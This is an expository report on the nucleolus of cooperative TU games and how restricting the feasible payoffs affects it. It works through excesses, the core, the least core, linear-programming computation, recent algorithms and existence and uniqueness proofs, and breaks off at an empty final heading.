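# The nucleolus of a cooperative game and how it changes when the feasible payoffs are restricted

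## Coalitional games, feasible payoffs and excesses

Cooperative game theory studies how people who can make binding agreements divide what they earn together. David Schmeidler introduced the nucleolus, one rule for choosing a division, in *The nucleolus of a characteristic function game* (1969). Under any proposed division, a group's shortfall is the amount it could earn on its own minus the amount the proposal pays it. The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on.

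Most applications concern shared costs or shared revenue. Hart's *Classical Cooperative Theory I* mentions airlines that split the cost of a runway. *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set* (Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura, 2019) describes a Swedish gas and oil company that had to divide the cost of a delivery tour among the customers on it. *A Cooperative Game-Theoretic Framework for Real-Time Deviation Settlement in Local Energy Communities* (2026) applies the nucleolus to small electricity markets. In such settings, the parties may not be free to choose any division. A contract may promise one of them a minimum, or a regulator may cap the gap between two charges, leaving fewer divisions to choose from.

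### Players, coalitions and worth

A game with transferable utility (TU game) has two parts: a set N of players, and a function v that assigns a number v(S), called the worth of S, to every coalition S, meaning any group of players. *Coalitional games with transferable utility* (Maschler, Solan and Zamir, 2013) defines worth as the most that the coalition can generate through cooperation. "Transferable" means that the members can split this amount among themselves in any way. The empty coalition has worth 0.

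Describing each coalition by a single number is a strong simplification, because what a coalition can earn may depend on what the other players do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the theory in 1944, proposed using the amount a coalition can guarantee itself against the remaining players. Hart points out that this is not always appropriate. The problem does not arise in an exchange economy, for example, because the members of a coalition trade only their own goods and outsiders cannot interfere.

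This report uses an example from Iñarra and colleagues throughout, called the 42-unit game here. Three players earn v(N) = 42 if they all work together. On their own, players 1 and 2 would earn v(12) = 20, players 1 and 3 would earn v(13) = 30, and players 2 and 3 would earn v(23) = 40. A single player earns 0.

A game is superadditive if two coalitions with no member in common never lose by merging, so v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) whenever S and T do not overlap. The 42-unit game is superadditive because a pair and the remaining player earn at most 40 apart and 42 together, while two single players earn 0 apart and at least 20 together. If all three earned only 35 together, the game would not be superadditive, since players 2 and 3 would earn more without player 1. Superadditivity is a natural assumption when a merged group can let its parts carry on as before, but Davis and Maschler do not assume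 it in *Existence of Stable Payoff Configurations for Cooperative Games*.

### Payoffs and excesses

A payoff vector x lists what each player receives, and x(S) is the total for the members of S. A preimputation is a payoff vector whose payoffs add up to v(N). An imputation is a preimputation that also gives each player at least what that player can get alone. In the 42-unit game, (−5, 20, 27) is a preimputation because the payoffs add up to 42, but not an imputation, because player 1 can get 0 alone. The equal split (14, 14, 14) is both. Imputations exist only if v(N) is at least the sum of the single players' worths, which is true of every superadditive game.

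The excess of a coalition S at x is

e(S, x) = v(S) − x(S).

Maschler and Peleg (1966), in *A Characterization, Existence Proof and Dimension Bounds for the Kernel*, interpret the excess of S as the amount S gains if its members leave to form their own coalition, or loses if the excess is negative. Hart calls it the coalition's "complaint", which is stronger when the excess is higher. The excesses at the equal split are as follows:

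| Coalition | Worth | Receives at (14, 14, 14) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| {2, 3} | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| {1, 3} | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| {1, 2} | 20 | 28 | −8 |
| {1} | 0 | 14 | −14 |
| {2} | 0 | 14 | −14 |
| {3} | 0 | 14 | −14 |

Coalition {2, 3} has the largest excess, 12, because players 2 and 3 together receive 28 but could get 40 by leaving. The table omits the whole group N and the empty coalition because their excesses are 0 at every preimputation. Authors differ on whether to list these two, but it makes no difference as long as the total to be divided stays the same.

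If player 1 transfers one unit to player 3, the excess of every coalition that contains player 3 but not player 1 falls by one, and the excess of every coalition that contains player 1 but not player 3 rises by one. The excesses of coalitions with both players or neither do not change. Lowering the excess of {2, 3} in this way therefore raises the excesses of {1, 2} and {1}.

The sign of the excess varies in the literature. *Non-Transferable Utility Coalitional Games via Mixed-Integer Linear Constraints* (2014) describes v(S) − x(S) as the canonical form for TU games, but Iñarra and colleagues and *The Core and the Nucleolus of S-T Transversal Games* (2026) use x(S) − v(S) and treat it as a coalition's welfare. Under their convention, the coalition {2, 3} has an excess of −12 at the equal split, and the aim is to make the smallest excess large. Both conventions lead to the same division.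 Here, a positive excess means that the coalition receives less than its worth.

### The core, and what to do when it is empty

The obvious wish is for a division at which no coalition has a reason to leave. The core is the set of all such divisions: the preimputations at which every excess is zero or negative. (Single players are coalitions too, so every point of the core is an imputation.) In the 42-unit game the three pairs impose the conditions

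x₁ + x₂ ≥ 20, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 30, x₂ + x₃ ≥ 40.

Each player appears in two of the three conditions, so adding the conditions gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 90. The players have only 42 to divide, and twice 42 is 84, so no division satisfies all three conditions and the core is empty. At every preimputation the excesses of the three pairs add up to 90 − 84 = 6 (at the equal split they are −8, 2 and 12), so at least one pair has a positive excess. The shortage is fairly small, since with a total of 45 the division (5, 15, 25) would meet each condition exactly. This game is superadditive, so superadditivity does not guarantee a nonempty core.

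In the early 1960s, game theorists looked for weaker kinds of stability. *The Bargaining Set for Cooperative Games* (Aumann and Maschler, 1964) used objections and replies. In the version now usual, an imputation belongs to the bargaining set if every objection has a reply. One player objects to another by threatening to join a better-paying coalition without them. The other replies by forming a coalition that excludes the objector and gives its members at least what they had or what the threat offered them. According to *The bargaining set* (Maschler, Solan and Zamir, 2013), the main advantage of the bargaining set over the core is that it is never empty.

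The bargaining set can be large, and *The kernel of a cooperative game* (Davis and Maschler, 1965) defined a smaller set inside it. The kernel consists of the imputations at which, for any two players, the largest excess among coalitions containing the first but not the second equals the largest excess among coalitions containing the second but not the first. The two may differ only if the player whose largest excess is smaller receives no more than that player could get alone. The kernel's appeal was at first more mathematical than intuitive. Maschler and Peleg admitted that the arguments for why players should prefer it to the rest of the bargaining set were "not too convincing", but they valued it because it was easier to compute and reflected symmetries between players.

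Schmeidler's nucleolus narrows the solution to a single point. This point always lies in the kernel, and therefore in the bargaining set, so proving that the nucleolus exists also proves that both sets are nonempty. Earlier proofs that the kernel is nonempty mostly relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a deep result from topology. The nucleolus also lies in the core whenever the core is nonempty (Peters, 2015, *The Nucleolus*). It still exists when the core is empty, as in the 42-unit game, where it is (4, 14, 24).

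### The triangle of feasible payoffs

Maschler, Solan and Zamir, in *The nucleolus*, define the nucleolus relative to a set of payoff vectors, here called the feasible payoff set X, because a minimum depends on the set over which it is taken. By default, X is the set of imputations, which one can draw when there are three players.

The imputations of the 42-unit game are the triples of non-negative numbers that add up to 42. They form a triangle, and at each corner one player gets everything. A point's distance from the side opposite a player's corner is proportional to that player's payoff, so the equal split is in the centre.

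```
             (42, 0, 0)
                 / \
                /   \
               /    |\
              /     | \
             /      |  \
            /       |   \
           /        |    \
          /         |     \
         /        E |      \
        /           |       \
       /            |        \
      /             |         \
     /              |R         \
    /_______________|___________\
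(0, 42, 0)                  (0, 0, 42)
```

E is the equal split (14, 14, 14) and R is the nucleolus (4, 14, 24), both plotted to the nearest character. The vertical line is the boundary of the constraint x₃ − x₂ ≤ 6, which allows player 3 to receive at most 6 more than player 2. The line runs from (36, 0, 6) on the right-hand side of the triangle to (0, 18, 24) on the bottom. Every point to its left, including E, satisfies the constraint. R violates it because player 3 receives 10 more than player 2.

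A linear constraint has the form a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ ≤ b, where a₁, a₂, a₃ and b are fixed numbers. The payoffs that meet it with equality form a plane, which crosses the plane of the triangle in a straight line. The constraint keeps one side of this line and discards the other. It treats all imputations alike if the line misses the triangle, or if the three coefficients are equal, so that it restricts only the total. A guaranteed minimum such as x₁ ≥ 10 gives a line parallel to a side and leaves a smaller triangle with corners (42, 0, 0), (10, 32, 0) and (10, 0, 32). With more players, the triangle becomes a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional simplex, and flat surfaces replace the lines.

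Players 2 and 3 together receive 42 − x₁, so the excess of {2, 3} is 40 − (42 − x₁) = x₁ − 2. Similarly, the excess of {1, 3} is x₂ − 12 and that of {1, 2} is x₃ − 22. Each pair's excess depends only on what the absent player receives, so it is constant along lines parallel to one side of the triangle. A payoff in the core would need x₁ ≤ 2, x₂ ≤ 12 and x₃ ≤ 22. Each condition defines a strip along one side of the triangle. The three strips have no point in common because the limits add up to only 36, which is less than 42, so the core is empty.

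Whether X is closed, bounded or convex matters for what follows. A set is closed if it contains its boundary, meaning that no sequence of its points converges to a point outside it. A set is bounded if the absolute value of every payoff in it is below some fixed number. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

The triangle of imputations is closed, convex and bounded. The set of preimputations is closed and convex but not bounded, since one player's payoff can grow without limit if another's falls by the same amount. Requiring x₁ > 10 would give a set that is not closed, and no division in it minimizes player 1's payoff. Convexity fails if player 1 must receive either nothing or at least 20, or if all payoffs must be whole numbers. Adding a constraint that a linear expression be at most or at least some constant keeps the set closed and convex,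 but can make it empty. For example, no imputation of the 42-unit game gives each player at least 20.

Closedness and boundedness are useful because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its minimum, a standard fact that Aumann recalls in *Lectures on Game Theory*. Convexity matters for whether the nucleolus is a single point.

A restriction on payoffs can affect a game in different ways. If the cap on the gap between players 2 and 3 applies only to the final division, v(23) is still 40 and the excesses at the remaining points are unchanged. If the cap also applies when players 2 and 3 go off on their own, they can no longer split their 40 as they please. Other changes, such as a tax on the joint earnings, alter the 42 itself and move the whole triangle. In each case, the question is whether the nucleolus stays the same, shifts slightly, or changes completely.

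## The definition: reducing the largest complaints first

The excess vector θ(x) lists the excesses of all coalitions at x from largest to smallest. The lists below again omit N and the empty coalition. Like words in a dictionary, two such lists are ordered by the first position where they differ. If k is that position, θ(x) is lexicographically smaller than θ(y) when θₖ(x) < θₖ(y).

The nucleolus of a feasible payoff set X is the set of points in X whose excess vector is lexicographically smallest. For the closed and convex sets considered here, exactly one such point exists, and the proof is in the next section.

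Schmeidler's original definition already allowed any closed set X of payoff vectors, not just the set of imputations. *The General Nucleolus and the Reduced Game Property* (Maschler, Potters and Tijs, 1992) generalized the definition further by allowing any finite list of continuous functions to replace the excesses. In one of its examples, which has no coalitions, a decision maker chooses a plan x, and Fⱼ(x) is the damage that the plan causes to city j.

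### Three divisions of 42 units

Iñarra and colleagues compare three divisions in the 42-unit game:

| Division | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} | Excess vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (14, 14, 14) | −8 | 2 | 12 | (12, 2, −8, −14, −14, −14) |
| (4, 24, 14) | −8 | 12 | 2 | (12, 2, −4, −8, −14, −24) |
| (4, 14, 24) | 2 | 2 | 2 | (2, 2, 2, −4, −14, −24) |

At the equal split, the pair {2, 3} has the largest excess, so it seems sensible to take 10 units from player 1. Giving them to player 2 satisfies {2, 3} almost completely but leaves {1, 3} short by 12. The first two entries of the excess vector are the same as before, and the third rises from −8 to −4, so this transfer makes things slightly worse. Giving the 10 units to player 3 instead leaves every pair short by only 2.

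No other division makes the largest excess this small. The excesses of the three pairs are x₃ − 22, x₂ − 12 and x₁ − 2, which add up to 6 at every preimputation. The largest is therefore at least 2, and it is exactly 2 only if all three are equal, which happens only at (4, 14, 24).

Iñarra and colleagues compare the rule to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of judging a society by its worst-off members, with coalitions in place of people. Anyone who applied Rawls's principle to the players themselves would choose the equal split over the nucleolus, because it gives the poorest player 14 rather than 4.

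### The least core

The least core is the set of points of X at which the largest excess is as small as possible. In the 42-unit game it contains only (4, 14, 24), so that point is the nucleolus.

In the 6-unit game, players 1 and 2 can earn 6 without player 3, all three together also earn 6, and every other coalition earns 0. At an imputation, the excess of {1, 2} is 6 − x₁ − x₂ = x₃. Since x₃ is never negative, the largest excess is at least 0, and it equals 0 exactly when player 3 gets nothing. The least core is therefore the whole line segment from (6, 0, 0) to (0, 6, 0). It includes the division that gives everything to player 1, even though players 1 and 2 have identical roles.

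The later entries of the excess vector separate these divisions:

| Division | Excess vector |
|---|---|
| (6, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, −6, −6) |
| (4, 2, 0) | (0, 0, −2, −2, −4, −4) |
| (3, 3, 0) | (0, 0, −3, −3, −3, −3) |

The first two entries, for {1, 2} and {3}, are zero along the whole segment. The third is minus the smaller of x₁ and x₂. It is lowest when x₁ and x₂ are equal, so the nucleolus is (3, 3, 0).

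### Why the nucleolus lies in the core

Suppose that the core is non-empty, and let y be a point in it. Then y is an imputation with no positive excess, so the first entry of θ(y) is at most 0. Let x be the nucleolus of the imputation set. Since θ(x) is lexicographically no larger than θ(y), the first entry of θ(x) is also at most 0. This entry is the largest excess at x, so x is in the core.

The proof uses only the first entry of the excess vector, so it also applies to every point of the least core. It works with another number ε in place of 0 too, so if some imputation keeps all excesses at or below ε, the nucleolus does as well. Maschler and colleagues quote the economist Martin Shubik, who concluded that when the core is empty, the nucleolus "represents its 'latent' position".

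This property explains much of the rule's appeal in cost sharing, where a group is unlikely to agree to pay more than it would on its own. However, the nucleolus is not the only rule with this property, because the centre of gravity of the core is also a core point.

For a restricted set X, the proof works only if X contains a core point y. In the 6-unit game, every core point gives player 3 nothing, so if a contract guarantees player 3 at least 1, X contains no core point. The nucleolus of X is then (2.5, 2.5, 1), which gives players 1 and 2 together 1 less than they could earn without player 3.

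### Why not minimise the sum of the excesses?

Adding up all the excesses and minimising the total may seem more natural than looking at the largest one first. In a TU game, though, this rule selects nothing. Each player belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ of the 2ⁿ coalitions, so the sum of all excesses is

Σ v(S) − 2ⁿ⁻¹ v(N),

which does not depend on x. In the 42-unit game the sum is −36 at all three divisions in the first table.

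Minimizing the sum of only the positive excesses does distinguish between divisions, but it leaves many ties. This sum is 14 at the equal split and 6 at the nucleolus. It is also 6 at (8, 12, 22), where the pair {2, 3} bears the entire shortfall and the other two pairs bear none. The sum doesn't depend on whether the shortfall is concentrated or spread out, whereas the nucleolus always spreads it out where possible.

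Giving the largest complaint absolute priority can be hard to defend. In the example of the cities, the lexicographic rule ranks a plan that causes damage of 4.9 in each of three cities above one that causes damage of 5 in one city and none in the others. Maschler and colleagues accept that some decision makers would rather keep the highest damage, or even raise it slightly, if many other cities gain a lot. They advise such decision makers to reject the nucleolus or modify it. They also point out that the ranking doesn't depend on which city suffers the damage, even though the same amount means less per head in a large city. Likewise, an excess of 2 counts equally for a coalition of two and a coalition of fifty.

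### A sequence of linear programs

A linear program minimises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. If X is defined by linear constraints, the following program finds the least core:

minimise ε

subject to v(S) − x(S) ≤ ε for every coalition S except N and the empty coalition, and x ∈ X.

The minimum ε is the lowest value that the largest excess can take, and the vectors x that attain it form the least core X₁. Some coalitions receive the same total at every point of X₁, so their excesses are fixed there. The second program leaves these coalitions out and minimises the largest remaining excess over X₁. This gives a smaller set X₂, and the procedure continues until only one point is left.

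Each round fixes the excess of at least one more coalition. If each remaining coalition had an excess below the optimal ε at some optimal point, then all remaining excesses would be below ε at the average of these points, and ε would not be the minimum. So at least one coalition has an excess of exactly ε at every optimal point. That coalition's total payoff varied before this round and is now constant, so the dimension of the set of remaining payoff vectors falls by at least one. The set of preimputations has dimension n − 1, so n − 1 programs are enough.

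This argument requires X to be convex because it relies on averages. If payoffs must be whole numbers, for example, different coalitions may have the largest excess at different optimal points. The algorithm of Maschler and colleagues handles this case by removing the largest value from the list in each round, whichever coalition it belongs to.

In the 6-unit game, the first program is

minimise ε

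subject to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 6 and x₁, x₂, x₃ ≥ 0,

x₃ ≤ ε for {1, 2}, and −x₃ ≤ ε for {3},

−x₁ ≤ ε for {1}, and −x₁ − x₃ ≤ ε for {1, 3},

−x₂ ≤ ε for {2}, and −x₂ − x₃ ≤ ε for {2, 3}.

The optimal value is ε = 0, which forces x₃ = 0. The coalitions {1, 2} and {3} now have a constant excess, so the second program omits them. With x₃ = 0, its constraints reduce to −x₁ ≤ ε and −x₂ ≤ ε, where x₁ + x₂ = 6. Its optimal value is −3, and its only solution is (3, 3, 0).

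In *Finding the Nucleolus of Large Cooperative Games*, Nguyen and Thomas (2014) work through a game in which three players earn 12 together, the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} earn 6, 7 and 8, and the single players earn 1, 2 and 5. Because their list of coalitions includes N, the first program stops at ε = 0, and its solution set is the whole core, a trapezoid in the triangle of imputations. The second program lowers the excesses of {3} and {1, 2} to −0.5, which fixes x₃ at 5.5 and leaves a line segment. The third lowers the excesses of {1, 3} and {2, 3} to −1.25 and leaves only the nucleolus, (2.75, 3.75, 5.5).

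**Choosing which coalitions to fix.** A program may have many optimal solutions, but a computer returns just one. In the first program for the 6-unit game, it may return (6, 0, 0). The coalitions {2} and {2, 3} also have an excess of 0 there, but not at every optimal solution. Fixing the excess of {2} at 0 would force x₂ = 0 in every later program, and the procedure would end at (6, 0, 0) instead of (3, 3, 0).

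A linear program can have several optimal solutions, which is easy to overlook because the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs, returns corner points. According to Nguyen and Thomas, an earlier study of vehicle routing overlooked this, and some of its published results were wrong.

Two remedies are common. *Computing the nucleolus of weighted voting games* (2008) uses an optimal solution in the relative interior of the solution set, where as few coalitions as possible have the largest excess. In the 6-unit game, any point strictly between the ends of the segment works. The other remedy uses the dual program, which has a variable for each constraint. If a constraint's variable is non-zero in an optimal dual solution, the constraint holds with equality at every optimal solution of the original program, so its coalition is safe to fix.

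**Adding a payoff-only constraint.** Suppose that a contract guarantees player 1 at least 4 units in the 6-unit game but does not change what coalitions can earn. Each program gains the row x₁ ≥ 4 and keeps its other rows. The first program still gives ε = 0 and x₃ = 0, now with x₁ between 4 and 6. The second program maximizes the smaller of x₁ and x₂, which gives (4, 2, 0).

The new row must stay in every program, even if it seems to have no effect at first. Here it does not raise the optimal value of the first program, but it decides the second. Dropping it after the first round would bring back (3, 3, 0), which violates the contract. Extra constraints do not increase the number of programs either, since they can only lower the dimension of X. (Coalitions whose total is already constant on X can be left out before the first program.)

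### The problem of 2ⁿ coalitions

Each program has a row for nearly every coalition. With 20 players there are about a million coalitions, with 30 about a billion, and with 100 more than 10³⁰. Different formulations change the number and size of the programs, but the programs remain very large. Nguyen and Thomas list a single linear program from 1972 with about (2ⁿ)! constraints, and another from 1974 with about 4ⁿ constraints and very large coefficients. Their method solves at most n − 1 large programs, each with n + 1 columns and 2ⁿ + n − 1 rows.

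Leaving out most of the rows at first helps in practice. A computer solves the program for a few coalitions, finds the coalition with the largest excess at the solution, adds its row if that excess violates the current bound, and solves again. Nguyen and Thomas used this method for weighted voting games, in which a coalition wins if its members' votes reach a quota, with up to 100 players. *Finding and verifying the nucleolus of cooperative games* (Benedek, Fliege and Nguyen, 2020) provides open-source code for general games with up to 30 players.

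A list of every coalition's worth already has 2ⁿ entries, so the programs are not especially large compared with the input. The problem is harder when the game has a short description, such as a network from which one can work out any coalition's worth. A method is usually called efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows at most like a fixed power of the length of this description. For several kinds of games, computing the nucleolus is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. Maggiorano, Sosso and Stauffer (2025) list flow games, minimum-cost spanning tree games and weighted threshold games among them in *Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games*.

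Much of the difficulty is in finding the coalition with the largest excess at a proposed division. From the second program onwards, the search must also skip the coalitions that earlier rounds have settled. Ebert and Ellerbrock (2026), in *Nucleolus Computation by Non-Zero-Constrained Optimization*, found that it is enough to be able to give every player an integer and find the coalition with the largest excess among those whose integers do not add up to 0. After the first round in the 6-unit game, players 1, 2 and 3 can be given the integers 1, −1 and 0. These add up to 0 for the settled coalitions {1, 2} and {3}, but not for {1}, {2}, {1, 3} or {2, 3}.

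Skipping the settled coalitions can make the search much harder. Ebert and Ellerbrock prove that a fast method for finding the worst coalition overall is not always enough for this search, even in games where adding players never lowers a coalition's worth. An approximate search is also risky, because they construct games with a number of players proportional to n in which changing worths by at most ε moves some players' nucleolus payoffs by 2ⁿε.

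### Algorithms from 2025 and 2026

Recent algorithms avoid the 2ⁿ rows by exploiting the structure of particular games.

In a convex game, a player adds at least as much to a large coalition as to any smaller coalition inside it. Such games always have a non-empty core. A polynomial-time algorithm for their nucleolus has existed since 2001, but it relies on the ellipsoid method, which solves linear programs in polynomial time but is slow in practice. Maggiorano and colleagues instead split the game into smaller ones. They find a coalition whose total payoff is the same throughout the least core, which also fixes the total for the remaining players. They then construct a smaller game for each of the two groups and repeat the procedure. The nucleolus of each smaller game gives its players the same payoffs as the nucleolus of the original game.

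Their algorithm runs in O(n³ · pₙ³ · EO) time, where EO is the time to look up one coalition's worth and pₙ is the number of look-ups needed to minimise a submodular function. (Submodularity is convexity with the inequality reversed.) The best bound they cite for pₙ is of order n⁵, so the algorithm needs on the order of n¹⁸ look-ups. Ignoring constants, n¹⁸ is smaller than 2ⁿ only for more than about 125 players. Their preliminary estimate for the older algorithm is at least of order n²¹, but neither bound is likely to be tight.

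Meinhardt (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Computing the Nucleolus*, rejects the new algorithm, arguing that the core and other solutions also carry over to the smaller games, so this property cannot pick out the nucleolus. But the algorithm also relies on the least core, which always contains the nucleolus and determines how much each group receives in each round. Repeating this until each group has one member leaves no choice between solutions, so the objection does not seem to refute the proof.

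In a **flow game**, the players own links in a network, and a coalition's worth is the largest flow it can send from a source to a destination. *Flow Games with Public Arcs* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) adds public links that any coalition may use. If every link has a capacity of one unit, the paper's algorithm finds the nucleolus in polynomial time, whether or not the core is empty. An algorithm from 2006 required a non-empty core. With general capacities, finding the nucleolus is NP-hard, even without public links.

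**Matroid games.** A matroid is a collection of "independent" sets that behave like linearly independent sets of vectors, and a base is a largest independent set. *Matroid Packing Games* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which a coalition's worth is the number of non-overlapping bases it contains. If the players are the edges of a connected network, for example, the bases are its spanning trees, the smallest sets of edges that connect every node. The paper's algorithm sorts the players into ordered groups and replaces the exponentially many coalition constraints with a polynomial number of constraints between these groups. It runs in polynomial time, whether or not the core is empty, if one can quickly check whether a set is independent.

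Ebert and Ellerbrock treat the spanning-tree case with a different method, and also treat arboricity games, where the cost of a set of edges is the number of cycle-free sets needed to cover it. In b-matching games, the players are the nodes of a network, and a coalition earns the total weight of the best set of links between its members, with at most b links at each node. Computing the nucleolus is NP-hard for limits of up to 3. For limits of up to 2, the complexity is open in general, but there is a polynomial-time method if only a constant number of nodes have the limit 2.

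*The Core and the Nucleolus of S-T Transversal Games* studies games on a network whose nodes fall into two classes, such as suppliers and customers. The players own the edges. A connector is a set of edges that links every node, directly or indirectly, to a node of the other class. A coalition's worth is the number of non-overlapping connectors it can form. The paper gives an algorithm that finds the nucleolus in polynomial time if the core is non-empty.

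### Do these methods survive an added constraint?

The general sequence of linear programs still works when the feasible payoffs are restricted, but it remains exponentially large. Whether the faster methods still work depends on whether they can find the coalition with the largest complaint at any division, or only at divisions with a special structure.

Ebert and Ellerbrock's approach is more robust because its search for the worst unsettled coalition works for any proposed division. If a contract adds x₁ ≥ 4, the computer first checks this inequality and then runs the same search. Arboricity games, spanning-tree games and the solved b-matching games therefore remain solvable in polynomial time with a moderate number of linear constraints on the payoffs alone. Convex games do too, since Ebert and Ellerbrock show that the search is also efficient for them, although this means returning to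 the ellipsoid method.

The splitting method of Maggiorano and colleagues is harder to apply when payoffs are restricted. Suppose that player 3 may receive at most 6 more than player 2, and the algorithm puts these two players into different groups. Neither smaller game contains both payoffs, so solving the games separately cannot enforce the cap. The constraint may also change the least core in the first round, and therefore the amounts that the two groups receive.

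Lu and colleagues prove a general theorem that reduces computing the nucleolus to two searches. One detects when a division lies outside the least core, and the other finds the unsettled coalition with the largest complaint at any division inside it. The theorem would still be useful if the payoffs were constrained, but their efficient searches for flow games depend on properties of the unconstrained least core. If the constraint moves the least core, those properties need a new proof.

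For matroid and transversal games, a constraint can conflict with the structure that makes the algorithms fast. Liu and colleagues show that when the core of a matroid packing game is non-empty, any player left out of a largest collection of non-overlapping bases receives nothing in the core. Guaranteeing such a player a positive minimum therefore rules out every core point, and the ordered groups no longer describe the remaining divisions. The problem may still be tractable, because Ebert and Ellerbrock's argument for spanning trees appears to use only general properties of matroids. No such alternative exists yet for transversal games, and the known algorithm cannot start if a constraint excludes the core.

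## Why there is exactly one such division

In the examples so far, only one division had the smallest excess vector. More generally, if the feasible payoff set X is non-empty, closed and bounded, at least one division in it has a lexicographically smallest excess vector. If X is also convex, exactly one division does.

### At least one division

The nucleolus minimizes a list of excesses rather than a single number, so the theorem that a continuous function reaches its minimum on a non-empty closed and bounded set does not apply directly. We cannot get around this by converting the lists into numbers, because no real-valued function represents the lexicographic order, as Torre (2006) points out in *The nucleolus is well posed*. Suppose a function f did so for pairs of numbers. Then f(a, 0) would be less than f(a, 1) for every real number a, and one could pick a fraction between them. Different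 values of a would give different fractions, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

The way around this is to minimise the entries one at a time. That works if each entry θₖ(x) varies continuously with x, which is not obvious, since the coalition in k-th place can change. The lecture notes *Cooperative Games* settle the point with a formula:

θₖ(x) = min { max { e(S, x) : S not in T } : T a set of k − 1 coalitions }.

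If we remove k − 1 coalitions, the largest remaining excess is smallest when we remove those with the largest excesses, and it is then the k-th largest excess. Each excess is continuous in x, and the maximum or minimum of finitely many continuous functions is continuous, so the k-th largest excess is also continuous in x.

For example, start from the equal split in the 42-unit game and let player 1 give t units to player 3. The excesses of {2, 3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2} become 12 − t, 2 and t − 8. The largest excess is 12 − t until t reaches 10, and t − 8 afterwards. The coalition with the largest excess changes at t = 10, but the largest excess does not jump, because both expressions equal 2 there.

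*course cooperative games* (2021), another set of lecture notes, proves existence by minimizing the entries of θ one at a time. Let X₁ be the set of points in X at which θ₁ is smallest. Since θ₁ is continuous, X₁ is non-empty and, like X, closed and bounded. Let X₂ be the set of points in X₁ at which θ₂ is smallest, and so on to the last entry. Each set is non-empty for the same reason, so the last one contains at least one point x.

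Any surviving point x is a lexicographic minimiser, because if a point y was eliminated in round k, then θ(y) agrees with θ(x) in the first k − 1 entries and is larger in the k-th.

This proof doesn't use convexity, and the only property of the excesses it uses is continuity. Maschler and colleagues therefore prove existence for any finite list of continuous functions on a non-empty compact set (for payoff vectors, a closed and bounded set). Any non-empty finite set of divisions is compact, so requiring whole-number payoffs cannot by itself prevent a nucleolus from existing.

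### Unbounded payoffs

The set of preimputations is not bounded, so proving that the prenucleolus exists requires a further argument. The proof in *Cooperative Games* states that the set of minimisers is compact without showing that it is bounded. Iñarra and colleagues prove existence only for superadditive games, in which the prenucleolus is always an imputation, and note that other games require a proof that the prenucleolus lies in a compact set.

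*course cooperative games* closes the gap by discarding hopeless candidates. Take any preimputation y and let μ be the largest excess at y. A preimputation with an excess above μ is worse than y in the very first entry, so one can ignore it. At each remaining point, the excess of every single player i is at most μ, which means that

xᵢ ≥ v(i) − μ.

No payoff can fall below this floor. The payoffs add up to v(N), so no payoff can grow without limit either, because another player's payoff would then have to fall below its floor. The remaining set is therefore bounded. It is also closed and contains y, so the existence proof applies to it.

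In the 42-unit game, the largest excess at the equal split y is 12. Any preimputation whose largest excess is at most 12 gives each player at least −12, and so gives no player more than 42 + 12 + 12 = 66. The excesses of the pairs narrow the region much further, to x₁ ≤ 14, x₂ ≤ 24 and x₃ ≤ 34, but the proof needs only the excesses of single players.

The same argument works for any non-empty closed set of preimputations, even an unbounded one, as long as y belongs to that set. The argument also requires the payoffs to have a fixed total. If X contained all payoff vectors regardless of their sum, one could keep lowering every excess indefinitely by raising every player's payoff.

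### At most one division

Suppose that two divisions x and y tie for the smallest excess vector. If X is convex, it also contains every mixture z = αx + (1 − α)y with α between 0 and 1. The proof of uniqueness shows that the mixture would beat both. It rests on a lemma in *course cooperative games*:

θ(αx + (1 − α)y) is lexicographically no larger than αθ(x) + (1 − α)θ(y).

To prove the lemma, list the coalitions in order of their excesses at z, largest first. Let a be the list of their excesses at x, in this same order, and let b be the list of their excesses at y. Excesses are linear in payoffs, so each coalition's excess at z is the mixture of its excesses at x and y. Hence

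θ(z) = αa + (1 − α)b.

The lists a and b follow the order set by z, so they need not run from largest to smallest. Sorting a gives θ(x), and sorting b gives θ(y). Sorting a list from largest to smallest moves the large numbers to the front, so it makes the list lexicographically larger or leaves it unchanged. Therefore a is no larger than θ(x), and b is no larger than θ(y). Mixing preserves this comparison, which proves the lemma. At the first position where either pair of lists differs, the mixture of a and b has a smaller entry than the mixture of θ(x) and θ(y).

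Now let x and y both have the smallest excess vector, θ*, and let α lie strictly between 0 and 1. By the lemma, θ(z) is no larger than θ*, and θ* is the minimum, so θ(z) = θ*. But θ(z) is a mixture of a and b, neither of which is larger than θ*, so it can equal θ* only if a and b both do. Every coalition therefore has the same excess at x as at y. For a single player i, these excesses are v(i) − xᵢ and v(i) − yᵢ, so xᵢ = yᵢ for every player and the minimiser is unique.

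The 6-unit game shows what happens to a pair of different divisions with equal excess vectors:

| Coalition | (4, 2, 0) | (2, 4, 0) | Midpoint (3, 3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | −4 | −2 | −3 |
| {1, 3} | −4 | −2 | −3 |
| {2} | −2 | −4 | −3 |
| {2, 3} | −2 | −4 | −3 |

Both outer divisions have the excess vector (0, 0, −2, −2, −4, −4). The coalitions with an excess of −2 in one division have −4 in the other, so averaging the two divisions gives these coalitions an excess of −3.

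*On Decomposition of Solutions for Coalitional Games* (Kroupa, 2019) states that every game has exactly one nucleolus with respect to any non-empty compact convex set of payoff vectors. The prenucleolus is also unique, because the capped set in the previous argument is convex.

The lemma also implies that moving from any other division in a convex set X towards the nucleolus, even slightly, lowers the excess vector. No other division is therefore a local optimum, so a search that keeps lowering the excess vector cannot get stuck before it reaches the nucleolus.

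### How much linearity the proof needs

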